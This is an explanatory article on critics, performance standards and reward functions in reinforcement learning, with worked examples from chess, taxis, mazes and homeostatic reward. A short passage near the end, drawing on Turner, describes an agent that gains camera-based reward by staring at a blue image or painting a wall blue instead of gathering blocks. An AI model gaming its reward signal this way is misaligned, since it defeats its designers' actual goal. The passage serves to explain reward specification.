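# Critics in reinforcement learning: how a fixed standard becomes reward

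## What is a critic in a learning agent?

A learning agent is a program or machine that gets better at a task by doing it. Its inputs show what happened, but not whether it was good. The critic is the part of the agent that evaluates what happened by comparing it with a standard the agent does not set. It then passes the result to the part that learns. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the critic outputs a single number called the reward.

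Most of the basic vocabulary comes from two textbooks. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence (third edition), defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. A percept, or observation, is what the agent takes in at one instant, and an action is what it does in response. The chapter's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its percept is which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing.

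The vacuum cleaner's behaviour can be written as a small table: it sucks when its square is dirty and moves to the other square when its square is clean. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, call a rule for choosing actions a policy. A policy maps states to actions, and a state is, informally, whatever information the agent has about its environment at that moment. A policy may also give probabilities, so that the agent sucks nine times in ten and moves away the other time.

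Any way of filling in the table gives an agent, including one that drives back and forth over the dirt forever. Ranking one table above another requires a criterion from outside the tables. Suppose the criterion awards one point for each clean square at each time step, over a thousand steps, and clean squares stay clean. Russell and Norvig claim that no agent then has a higher expected score than the simple policy above. If the criterion also subtracts a point for every move, the policy produces the same percepts and behaviour but scores badly, because the machine keeps moving between two clean squares.

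### The four-part learning agent

Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four parts. The performance element chooses actions. The critic judges the agent's progress against a fixed performance standard and gives feedback to the learning element, which uses it to modify the performance element so that it does better in future. The problem generator suggests actions that may be poor in the short run but will teach the agent something. Without these suggestions, the performance element would keep choosing whatever looks best given the agent's current knowledge.

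Their example is an automated taxi. The performance element holds the knowledge and procedures the taxi uses to choose its driving actions. After the taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, the critic observes the shocking language of the other drivers and reports it to the learning element. The learning element forms a rule that the turn was a bad action and installs the rule in the performance element. The problem generator might suggest trying out the brakes on different road surfaces.

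The example doesn't explain the standard's role. The taxi's microphone picks up the swearing only as a sound, which counts against the turn only if the taxi's standard includes something about disturbing other drivers. Russell and Norvig do list avoiding such disturbance among the desirable qualities of a taxi, along with short trips, safety, comfort and profit, and they point out that some of these conflict. The turn may well have been a good one if judged on trip time alone.

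The taxi can learn some things without this kind of judgment. If it brakes on a wet road, it can find out how much it slows down by comparing what it expected with what happened. It can also record that badly shaken passengers leave no tip, but the standard has to mark that loss as bad before the taxi can learn to drive more gently. In Russell and Norvig's account, the standard in effect singles out part of the incoming percept as a reward or a penalty. They interpret pain and hunger in animals the same way, as hard-wired standards.

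They also insist that the standard stay fixed and that we think of it as outside the agent. A taxi that could edit its own standard could deal with the swearing by no longer counting it.

### Reward and return

Reinforcement learning turns this arrangement into a loop over time steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state. The reward is a number, and a negative reward is a penalty. If low reward follows an action, the learning algorithm may change the policy so that it selects a different action in that state next time.

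The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which is not the same as taking the largest reward on offer at each step. Sutton and Barto make the aim exact with the return, the sum of the rewards that follow step $t$. Usually they discount it, multiplying later rewards by powers of a number $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

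Take the taxi again, with made-up numbers. It cuts across the three lanes, and the next three rewards are +2 for the time saved, −5 for the other drivers' reaction and +10 for the fare. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is

$$G_0 = 2 + 0.9 \times (-5) + 0.81 \times 10 = 2 - 4.5 + 8.1 = 5.6$$

Suppose that waiting for a gap would have given rewards of −1, 0 and +12, because a calmer passenger tips. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is 8.72, so waiting is the better choice even though cutting across gives a larger first reward. With $\gamma = 0$ only the first reward counts, and cutting across is better, with 2 against −1. The discount rate therefore affects which behaviour counts as good. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of +1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

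In the four-part agent, the policy is the performance element, the algorithm that updates it is the learning element, and the reward is the critic's output. Sutton and Barto's scheme has no separate problem generator. Exploration does that job instead. The agent has to try new actions to find out what they are worth, and it often gives up some reward to do so.

### Where the critic came from

Russell and Norvig's diagram closely resembles a design from the 1970s. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1977) described a learning system with six components in *A Model for Learning Systems*, and Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues (1978) set the model out at length in an encyclopedia article, *Models of Learning Systems*. They wanted a common language for adaptive control, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence, where researchers often used different terms for the same problem. Like Russell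 and Norvig's agent, the system has a performance element, a learning element and a critic. It also has an instance selector that chooses the training examples, a "blackboard" that holds the information the components share, and a "world model" of fixed assumptions, including the standard that the critic applies. The learning system cannot alter its own world model, but its designer can, and so can a second learning system stacked on top of it.

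Buchanan and colleagues give this critic three roles, which they call evaluation, localization and recommendation. It always evaluates, but it may also locate the error and the reason for it, and it may recommend a repair.

One of their cases, a poker program by D. A. Waterman, has a critic that does all of this. The program bets by applying a list of rules. After a bet, the critic decides whether the bet was acceptable, identifies the features of the game that matter for choosing the right bet, and gives the bet the program should have made. The learning element then writes a new rule and puts it ahead of the rule that caused the mistake. Buchanan and colleagues admit that the border between critic and learning element is blurry here. By their convention, the critic decides what kind of change the system needs, and the learning element works out how to make it.

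In their 1981 report *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems*, Thomas Dietterich and Bruce Buchanan give the critic much the same tasks: evaluating performance, locating responsibility for it, and recommending changes. They add that the critic's standard can come from knowledge outside the system, knowledge already inside it, or a deeper search than the performance element made. The two versions of Waterman's program roughly match the first two sources. In one, an expert player served as the critic. In the other, the program inferred what it should have bet from the opponent's next action and a set of built-in axioms. Deeper search suits games especially well. A program that chose its move by looking two moves ahead can look six ahead afterwards, without a time limit, and use the result to grade its choice.

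A reward provides only an evaluation. The learner cannot tell from a reward of −5 at the end of a poker hand which bet lost the money or what it should have bet instead. In reinforcement learning, it has to work out for itself which decisions were responsible, a difficulty that Marvin Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in 1961, and it finds better actions by trying them. This makes learning slower than it would be with Waterman's expert at the table. But a critic that only counts the chips doesn't need to know how to bet, as it would if it had to name the right bet. Buchanan and colleagues regard evaluation as the one role that learning cannot do without, so a reward is close to the least that a critic can supply.

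### Teachers and critics

The word "critic" had entered machine learning separately a few years earlier, as a contrast to "teacher." A teacher gives the learner the right answer for each training example, as in supervised learning, while a critic only grades the learner's own answer.

Widrow, Gupta and Maitra tested learning with a critic on blackjack in *Punish/Reward* (1973). In blackjack, the player must repeatedly decide whether to take another card. Their learner was an adaptive threshold element, a simple unit that adds up its weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. It had no prior knowledge of the game or its objective. After a win, the training procedure rewarded the decisions of that game by adjusting the weights as though each decision had been correct. After a loss, it punished them by adjusting the weights as though the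 opposite decision had been correct. The unit learned to play close to the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out.

The procedure turns a grade into the kind of answer a teacher would give. This is easy with two options, because "wrong" then implies the other one. With twenty options, it would leave nineteen candidates. The grading also punishes a sound decision in an unlucky hand as much as a foolish decision, so the learner needs many hands for the luck to average out.

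Two early controllers learned the same task, balancing a pole, from different kinds of feedback. The pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller must keep it upright by pushing the cart along a short track. Sutton and Barto recount that Widrow and Smith in 1964 used supervised learning, with instruction from a teacher who could already balance the pole. Michie and Chambers in 1968 gave their controller only a failure signal, which arrived only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

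By this distinction, Waterman's poker critic is partly a teacher, since it supplies the right bet. Buchanan and colleagues do not make this distinction. In their account of a pattern classifier, the critic computes the difference between the program's output and the known correct output, which is ordinary supervised learning. Sutton and Barto write that they took the term from Widrow's paper and that Buchanan's group arrived at it independently of him. Reinforcement learning therefore inherited the narrower sense, in which a critic grades but does not correct.

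### Two meanings of the word

"Critic" acquired a further meaning when Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a controller for the same pole-balancing task from two neuron-like units. One, the associative search element, learned which way to push the cart. The other, the adaptive critic element, learned to evaluate the situation from moment to moment, which gave the search element feedback during the long stretches without a failure signal. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later showed how a similar algorithm fits into the general theory of sequential decisions. Designs of this type are called actor–critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of the expected future return.

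The adaptive critic element learns to predict the failure signal, which is the actual grade. Its estimates are uninformed at first, and the failure signal corrects them. Sutton and Barto make the same distinction between reward and value, the return an agent can expect from a given state. They treat rewards as primary and values as predictions of rewards, which could not exist without them. Michie and Chambers worked on pole balancing without an adaptive critic element, but the problem does require a failure signal, because otherwise nothing would define a fallen pole as a failure.

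From here on, "critic" alone means the part of a learning system that compares what happened with the standard and reports how well the agent did. We call the learned estimate of future reward a "value critic", even where the literature uses only "critic", as in "actor–critic".

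## Why does being checkmated not tell a program that it did badly?

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig use a chess example to argue for the critic. A program receives a percept indicating that it has checkmated its opponent, which means the opposing king is under attack and no legal move can save it. They argue that the program still needs a performance standard to know that this is good, because the percept doesn't include that information. The same argument applies when the program loses. Its input shows that its own king is under attack with no way out, but doesn't indicate whether the program should try to reach such positions or avoid them.

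A designer has to give a program the rules of chess and the aim of winning separately, because the rules would be the same for a player who was trying to lose. This sounds odd to chess players, since people learn the two together. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes a program that learned to play better than the person who wrote it. He lists the rules of the game and "a sense of direction" separately among the things it started with.

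### One percept, three standards

In a selfmate, a type of composed chess problem, White must force Black to give checkmate while Black does everything legal to avoid it. A program that solves selfmates as White receives the percept "my king is checkmated" whenever it succeeds. A program that only records games for an archive sometimes receives the same percept, but its job goes equally well whoever wins.

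Suppose there are two policies, with made-up results. Policy A ends up mated in 2 games out of 10, and policy B in 7 out of 10. If we score only this one percept and ignore everything else that happens in the games, the averages per game are:

| Standard | Score for "my king is checkmated" | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | −1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | A |
| Selfmate | +1 | +0.2 | +0.7 | B |
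| Recording games | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

The games are the same in every row. The selfmate solver also needs chess skill, because Black resists and White has to know as much about how pieces move and how opponents reply as in an ordinary game.

### The same data fit opposite rewards

The argument can also be made formally. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) includes a short primer on the standard mathematical model of a decision problem. In this model, one rule gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a separate rule for reward assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

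We can write the same thing for percepts. Let $o_t$ be the percept at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $h_t$ everything the agent has perceived and done up to that point. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, and the environment $p$ gives the probability of each next percept. The probability of a whole game is then

$$P(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T) = p(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

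The reward function $R$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Replacing $R$ with $-R$ therefore leaves the probability of every possible game unchanged. It does change which policy is best. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy under $R$, then

$$J_{-R}(\pi) = -J_R(\pi)$$

so whenever policy A beats policy B under one reward function, B beats A under the other. A learner that tried to work out its reward function from its percepts would find that $R$ and $-R$ explain them equally well. A million more games wouldn't help. If the learner leaned toward $R$ before the first game, it would lean toward $R$ by exactly the same amount after the last one.

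There are two caveats. First, the formula takes the policy as given, but a program trained on $R$ will learn a different policy from one trained on $-R$, and so play different games. Someone watching could use that difference to guess which reward function the program has, but the program needed the reward function before it could start to play differently. Second, a designer can make the reward one of the program's inputs. If that input counts as part of the percept, then the percepts do carry the reward. Either way, somebody had to choose the input and decide which direction was good.

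### Why prediction is different

A program can learn a lot about chess without anyone deciding which outcomes are good, just as the taxi can learn how well its brakes work. If the program predicts its opponent's next move, the next percept supplies the right answer. It could learn to predict its own defeat ten moves ahead with perfect accuracy, but nothing in that training would lead it to avoid defeat.

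Russell and Norvig allow that prediction has a standard in a sense, "the universal one of making predictions that agree with experiment." This standard ranks predictions only by their accuracy, so a correct forecast of a loss scores as well as a correct forecast of a win. It would also be a strange guide to choosing moves, because a program that played to make its own forecasts accurate would do well to steer toward short, forced games, including those in which it is quickly checkmated.

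The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* distinguishes more explicitly between learning that depends on the external standard and learning that mostly doesn't. A more accurate model of the world is almost always worth having, whatever the standard is, though a simple model that is slightly wrong can be more useful than a perfect but extremely complex one because it takes less computation. The agent needs information from the standard when it learns a utility function, which scores outcomes, or a reflex, which goes straight from percept to action. The ordinary chess program and the selfmate solver could therefore share one model of the game, but they would need different utility functions.

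### Four objections

Many games show the player a score, but a score is just another percept, and a program can't tell from it alone how well it is doing. In golf, for example, the lower score wins. A program that saw 68 after one round and 75 after another, and knew nothing else, could not tell which round to repeat. If its designer had assumed that higher scores were better, the program would learn to take extra strokes.

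Abel and Ho (2026) similarly argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" gets its meaning from preferences over ways of behaving. They draw on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, in which many different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. Doubling the utility of every outcome, or adding 100 to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but reversing the signs reverses them. So the designer can choose the scale, but the direction matters, and a number on a screen doesn't show whether higher or lower is better. A visible score still makes the designer's job much easier, since the whole standard may be just "more is better" or "fewer is better."

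A large language model is a harder case because it has apparently read that being checkmated is bad, and will say when asked that chess players dislike it. The Gureckis Lab's *Intro to RL*, a set of teaching notes, explains that most such models learn by predicting the next word, with no explicit teacher. A model trained this way can learn that players dislike losing just as it can learn that bishops move diagonally. Both are facts about chess, and they are equally useful whether the model's goal is to win a game, compose a selfmate, or write a story whose hero loses.

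I think this objection is partly right, though. Given the opening moves of a game, a model that predicts text will tend to continue as the players in its training data would have. Most of those players were trying to win, so the model may copy that aim along with their moves and play to win without ever having received a reward. If the training data contained only selfmates, the model would play to get itself checkmated. A designer can also use what the model has learned about people to build a critic, which is a later topic.

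Another way to learn what people want is to watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. In the fourth edition's example, the automated taxi doesn't know that people dislike loud noises, and it blows its horn continuously so that pedestrians know it is coming. People cover their ears, swear, and possibly cut the wires to the horn, which gives the taxi evidence for updating its utility function.

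But the taxi can only use this evidence if it assumes a link between behaviour and preference. Take a simple model of choice, in which a person picks option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$. Here $R(a)$ is how much the person values the option and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose what they value. With $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and with a large positive $\beta$ they nearly always choose what they value most. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to choose what they value least. Since

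$$\beta R(a) = (-\beta)(-R(a))$$

a person with $\beta$ and $R$ makes exactly the same choices as a person with $-\beta$ and $-R$. After watching a thousand pedestrians cover their ears, the taxi still can't exclude the possibility that they love the horn and keep acting against their own wishes. People dismiss this idea at once, because they assume that others mostly do what they want. That is a very reasonable assumption, but the taxi can't get it from the ears.

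Even if the taxi learns what pedestrians want, its standard must also give their wishes some weight, as with the swearing drivers. A chess program might infer from its opponent's moves that the opponent wants to avoid mate, and use that knowledge to win.

With inverse reinforcement learning, the designer no longer has to write out every preference, and can instead supply a standard closer to "do what these people want," leaving the agent to learn the details. When the performance measure is unknown or hard to specify, the fourth edition recommends a design of this general type, in which the agent is uncertain about its true objective. The rule for learning from people still stays fixed, including its assumption that $\beta$ is positive.

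Finally, the pain of a burn doesn't seem to need an outside standard to make it bad. Russell and Norvig would answer that the standard is hard-wired, because evolution has built the animal so that the signal from its nerves works as a penalty. Someone could reply that this only describes pain from the outside, and that feeling pain already includes experiencing what is happening as bad. I don't think the checkmate argument refutes this reply. If the reply is right, at least one kind of percept comes with its own evaluation. The chess program would still need an outside standard, because its percept is an arrangement of pieces.

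There is good evidence that, for other sensations, the same stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. Kent Berridge's review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes this effect, called alliesthesia. Warmth is more rewarding when we are cold and coolness when we are hot, and the nasty taste of seawater becomes rewarding to someone short of sodium.

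### How one drink can be a reward or a penalty

A fixed standard can give the same final position different scores on different days, because its rule can take the agent's condition as one of its inputs. For example, a chess program could have the rule "+1 for getting mated if today's event is a selfmate contest, −1 otherwise."

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule of this type for animals. Theories of conditioning hold that animals seek reward, but often define reward as whatever animals seek. To avoid this circularity, Keramati and Gutkin define reward by something biologists can measure independently. Bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose close to an ideal level, called the set point, and this regulation is called homeostasis. They define an animal's "drive"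 as its distance from the set point, and the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces drive.

In the simplest version, with one quantity, let $h$ be its current level, $h^*$ the set point and $k$ the amount that the outcome adds. Then

$$r = |h^* - h| - |h^* - (h + k)|$$

Suppose the set point for water is 10 and a drink adds 2. For an animal at level 6, the drink reduces the distance to the set point from 4 to 2, so the reward is +2. For an animal at 10, the same drink increases the distance from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2. For an animal at 9, the drink moves it from one below the set point to one above, so the reward is 0. The set point and the formula are the same in all three cases.

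The simple version is flawed because the drink earns +2 at both level 6 and level 8, although the animal is thirstier at 6. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula raises each deviation to a power $n$, adds the results for all the quantities the body regulates, and takes the $m$-th root. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the distance. The drink then earns 16 − 4 = 12 at level 6, but only 4 − 0 = 4 at level 8. They show that choosing $n > m > 1$ also makes the model avoid risk, because it penalizes a rare large deviation more than frequent small ones.

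They also prove that, if the animal discounts future rewards, the policy that collects the most reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations. Discounting is essential because without it, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, regardless of what happened in between. Take an animal at level 6 again, using plain distance. It can drink twice and reach 10, for rewards of +2 and +2. Or it can first let itself fall to 0 and then drink 10 units, for rewards of −6 and +10. Both paths total 4. With a discount of 0.9 per step, drinking right away is worth 3.8, while falling to 0 first is worth only 3.

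An animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a drink did for it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal estimates the effect from taste and other sensations in the mouth, and computes the reward from that. They apply the idea to an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water, and the experimenters then replaced the green key with a yellow one. Animals that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it. Animals that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach showed no interest in the yellow key, even though the water would have met their need equally well. The same idea would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes like food but has no calories.

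So this critic works from percepts, as Russell and Norvig's does, and misleading percepts can cause it to make mistakes. Its set point also has to come from somewhere, and Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that homeostatic theories leave the origin of set points to evolution.

### Rats and the salt lever

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) is the clearest demonstration that a change in bodily state can reverse an animal's response to the same stimulus. The researchers repeatedly presented rats with a metal lever for a short time, followed each time by a taste about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to be repelled by the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium, a state the animals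 had never experienced.

The rats jumped on the lever and gnawed it the first time they encountered it again in this state, even though intense salt had always tasted disgusting to them. The researchers also found more Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in nerve cells, in several brain regions involved in motivation, including the ventral tegmentum and the nucleus accumbens.

A learner that stores a running average of the rewards that followed the lever would keep avoiding it, because all of those rewards were negative, until it had tasted salt in the new state and found it good. A learner that stores the fact that the lever delivers a large dose of salt, and works out what the dose is worth from its current sodium level, would switch as soon as its sodium ran low, as the rats did. With a set point of 10 and a dose of 4, the homeostatic formula gives −4 for a rat at level 10 and +4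 for a rat at level 5.

The experiment doesn't show that rat brains compute this formula. The rats were reacting to a lever that predicted salt, so their behaviour is direct evidence about an estimate of future reward, which is what a value critic produces, and only indirect evidence about the reward itself. Robinson and Berridge used their result to challenge the view that desires come simply from past associations with reward, which they describe as dominant in addiction neuroscience and reinforcement modelling. The result may not extend to every kind of learning. If an animal has learned an action to get some food and its bodily state then changes, it may have to taste the food again before the action changes.

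*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) had already reported that cues for salt gain value in sodium-depleted rats before the rats have tasted salt while depleted. It also describes earlier experiments in which depleted rats sought out a sour or bitter taste that had once accompanied salt, even when the drink contained no salt.

Later researchers modeled the effect and looked for its mechanism. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to cover how the brain might adjust learned values to the state of the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies homeostatic reward to the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger that many theories link to reward learning.

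The experimental evidence on dopamine is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area respond to the taste of salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance, as a homeostatic account would predict. Shutting down the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine from this area, weakened the animals' motivation for salt. But when the researchers blocked only the dopamine receptors there, salt appetite did not change, although the drug did change how much water the animals drank. So salt appetite doesn't seem to require dopamine in the accumbens, even though the dopamine neurons seem to track the need for salt.

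## How does a reward function turn a standard into a number?

A reward function is the rule a critic uses to assign a number to each step. Before choosing any numbers, the designer has to decide what the rule may depend on. For example, the vacuum cleaner's standard gave one point for each clean square at each time step. A reward function for this standard needs the condition of both squares as input, but the machine's percept covers only the square it is in. A rule based on the percept alone could give a point whenever that square is clean, but then a machine that stays on a clean square and never visits the other one would get the maximum reward.

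| The reward depends on | Written as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the latest percept | $R(o)$ | +1 if the vacuum cleaner's own square looks clean |
| the state | $R(s)$ | +1 for each clean square, wherever the machine is |
| the state and the action | $R(s, a)$ | the same, minus 1 for a move |
| the transition (state, action, next state) | $R(s, a, s')$ | −9 if a chess program's queen disappears between one position and the next |
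| the whole history | $R(h)$ | 0 for a chess game that ends in a draw by repetition |

In most of the literature, the reward depends on the state and action or on the transition, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*. A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Every row of the table except the last meets this definition.

The last row is there because a chess player may claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time, and the pieces on the board don't show whether it has. The designer can give the reward function the history of the game, or can add a record of past positions to the state. Adding to the state always works in principle, because a state can contain everything that has happened so far. But an agent whose state contains its full history never visits the same state twice, so it has little to learn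 from. Even with only two percepts and two actions, there are $4^{20}$ different histories of twenty steps, or about a trillion.

A compromise is to compute the reward from the last few percepts. In Murphy's example from the video game Minecraft, a single frame rarely shows whether the player has managed to "shear the sheep to obtain wool." The designers trained a network to score the last several frames against a written description of the goal, and used the score as the reward.

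### From a score for the history to a reward for each step

Many standards apply to a whole course of events, but a reinforcement learner gets its feedback one step at a time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose a function $u$ gives a score to every history, including unfinished ones. Let $h$ be the history so far, $t$ the next step, and $h \cdot t$ the history with that step added. The reward for the step is the score after it minus the score before it:

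$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

If $h_0$ is the empty history and $h_n$ the history after $n$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$[u(h_1) - u(h_0)] + [u(h_2) - u(h_1)] + \cdots + [u(h_n) - u(h_{n-1})] = u(h_n) - u(h_0)$$

When the rewards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the empty history scores 0, the total reward equals the score of the full history. The policy with the highest expected total reward therefore also has the highest expected score.

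In chess, the simplest choice is to score a win +1, a loss −1, and a draw or an unfinished game 0. The score stays at 0 until the last move, so every earlier reward is 0 and the last reward equals the final score. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes this as the usual reward for training a chess program.

A designer could also score unfinished games by how promising they look. Suppose the scores over a very short won game are 0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 1. Each reward is the change in score, so the rewards are 0.2, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1, as before. The program now gets some feedback on every move, and the total still depends only on the result.

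This no longer works if later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a single reward of 1 on the fourth move is worth 0.729, but the spread-out rewards are worth about 0.772. Another won game of the same length, with different scores along the way, would give a different total, so the learner would start to prefer some wins to others without any basis in the standard. Reward shaping, covered later, includes a correction for this. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward uses the same formula, with $u$ equal to minus the animal's drive, so without discounting only the animal's first and last conditions mattered.

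The method is completely general, but the designer still has to write $u$. The resulting reward may also depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent, or even a bounded outside observer, may be unable to compute such a reward, since doing so can require remembering the complete history.

### Clipping and adding constants

Even when a designer has a good score to work from, converting it into rewards can change the standard. Agents learning to play Atari video games usually receive the change in the game's score at each step as their reward. Some games award single points and others award hundreds, so designers often clip each reward to between −1 and 1 to make the same learning settings work across many games.

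Suppose a player in a maze game has time either to eat ten dots, one after another, or to catch one ghost. Each dot is worth 10 points and the ghost 400, so the dots would add 100 to the score and the ghost 400. Clipping caps each reward at 1, which makes the total reward 10 for the dots and 1 for the ghost. An agent trained on the clipped rewards should therefore choose the dots, even if it had time to eat only two, although catching the ghost would earn a higher score.

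Dividing every reward by 400 would also have brought the numbers into range, and the ghost would still have been ahead, 1 to 0.25. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Clipping can change it, because it shrinks large rewards more than small ones. Clipping has no effect in Pong because every scoring event is worth one point.

Adding the same constant $c$ to every reward can change how policies rank if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, because an episode of $T$ steps gains $cT$. The ranking stays the same if every episode has the same number of steps. It also stays the same in a task that never ends, because with discount $\gamma$ the constant adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy.

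Suppose an agent is in a maze. Reaching the exit gives +10 and ends the episode, and falling into a pit gives −10 and also ends it. The exit is 6 steps away and the pit is 1 step away. The agent has at most 50 steps, and there is no discounting. Here are the returns of four policies when the designer adds $c$ to the reward on every step:

| Policy | Steps | $c = 0$ | $c = -1$ | $c = +1$ | $c = -5$ |
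|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the exit | 6 | 10 | 4 | 16 | −20 |
| Take a detour to the exit | 12 | 10 | −2 | 22 | −50 |
| Wander, then leave on the last step | 50 | 10 | −40 | 60 | −240 |
| Walk into the pit | 1 | −10 | −11 | −9 | −15 |

With $c = 0$, every route to the exit is worth the same. Murphy gives a similar example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at the goal and no discounting, where moving away from the goal is worth as much as moving toward it because the agent can always come back. A small penalty per step breaks the tie in favour of the shortest route, as would discounting. Murphy gives −1 per step as the standard reward for shortest-path problems. A bonus per step makes the agent stay as long as it can. Once the penalty is larger than 4 per step, the best of the four policies is to jump into the pit, since that ends the penalties soonest.

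If the designer also added the constant to every step the agent did not use, up to the limit of 50, all four returns would change by $50c$ and their ranking would stay the same. Designers don't ordinarily do this, because an episode produces no rewards after it ends. So in the maze, a reward of 0 represents the value of being finished.

### What a camera image leaves out

A reward function may lack the information it needs to assign the right number, even if the designer has chosen the right number for every situation. Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, imagines a reward function that receives an image from an agent's camera and returns the grade that a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. Turner argues that this reward function could still fail, because very different situations can produce the same image and so receive the same grade. A fully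 black image might mean that the lens cap is on or that something terrible has happened. A picture of people dying might be a real scene or a perfect fake.

Turner's simplest example is a reward that increases with the number of blue pixels in the camera image. A capable agent may get more of this reward by showing itself a solid blue image forever than by looking for blue things. A reader's summary of the post gives a more familiar example, in which the designer wants the agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for having blue in view. This could work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks. But if the room also contains a paintbrush and blue paint, painting the wall may be easier and give more reward. For example, if the gathered blocks fill 40% of the image and a painted wall fills all of it, the wall gives two and a half times as much reward per step.

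The reward function is the same with or without the paint, so a designer can't tell from the formula alone whether it is good. Turner concludes that a reward function can only be right or wrong for a particular environment. He has since stopped believing that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, and now thinks of reward as a signal that shapes the agent during training. The argument from missing information doesn't seem to depend on his earlier view, because a training signal computed from the image can't distinguish a blue wall from blue blocks either.

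Turner says that richer percepts probably make the problem smaller, and that it goes away if the agent observes the full state of a finite, deterministic world. In such a world, a designer can always find a reward function whose only optimal policy is a desirable one. The simplest gives 1 for the action the desired policy would take in each state and 0 for any other. But this requires the designer to know the right action in every state, which leaves little to learn. Grading whole sequences of percepts also helps, since the sequence would show the agent picking up the brush. The designer may also have information that the agent lacks, and could compute the reward from that.

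### Which standards fit into one number?

The right numbers can be difficult to find, and for some standards they may not exist. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, they always exist, because we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

There is a simple standard that a Markov reward cannot express. Suppose a program writes a report in two parts. In each part it chooses British or American spelling, and either is fine as long as the two parts match. There are four policies, BB, AA, BA and AB, and the standard accepts the first two and rejects the others. The state is just the part that the program is writing, so the reward function can use four numbers: $x_B$ and $x_A$ for the two spellings in part one, and $y_B$ and $y_A$ for the two spellings in part two. The value $V$ of a policy is the sum of its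 two rewards, so

$$V(BB) + V(AA) = x_B + y_B + x_A + y_A = V(BA) + V(AB)$$

If both matching policies were better than both mixed ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. The two sides are equal whatever the four numbers are, so no choice of numbers works. The same argument holds with discounting, which only multiplies $y_B$ and $y_A$ by $\gamma$, and it holds if the program alternates between the two states forever.

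We can fix this by including the spelling of part one in the state for part two. The reward function can then give +1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so $V(BB) = V(AA) = 1$ and $V(BA) = V(AB) = 0$. The equation no longer holds, because the reward for British spelling in part two now depends on the spelling in part one.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the reverse of this example, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They consider a designer who wants to convey a task to a learning agent through a reward function. The designer can define the task by dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, by ranking policies, or by ranking the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward function can express some tasks of each kind. Another of their examples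 is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

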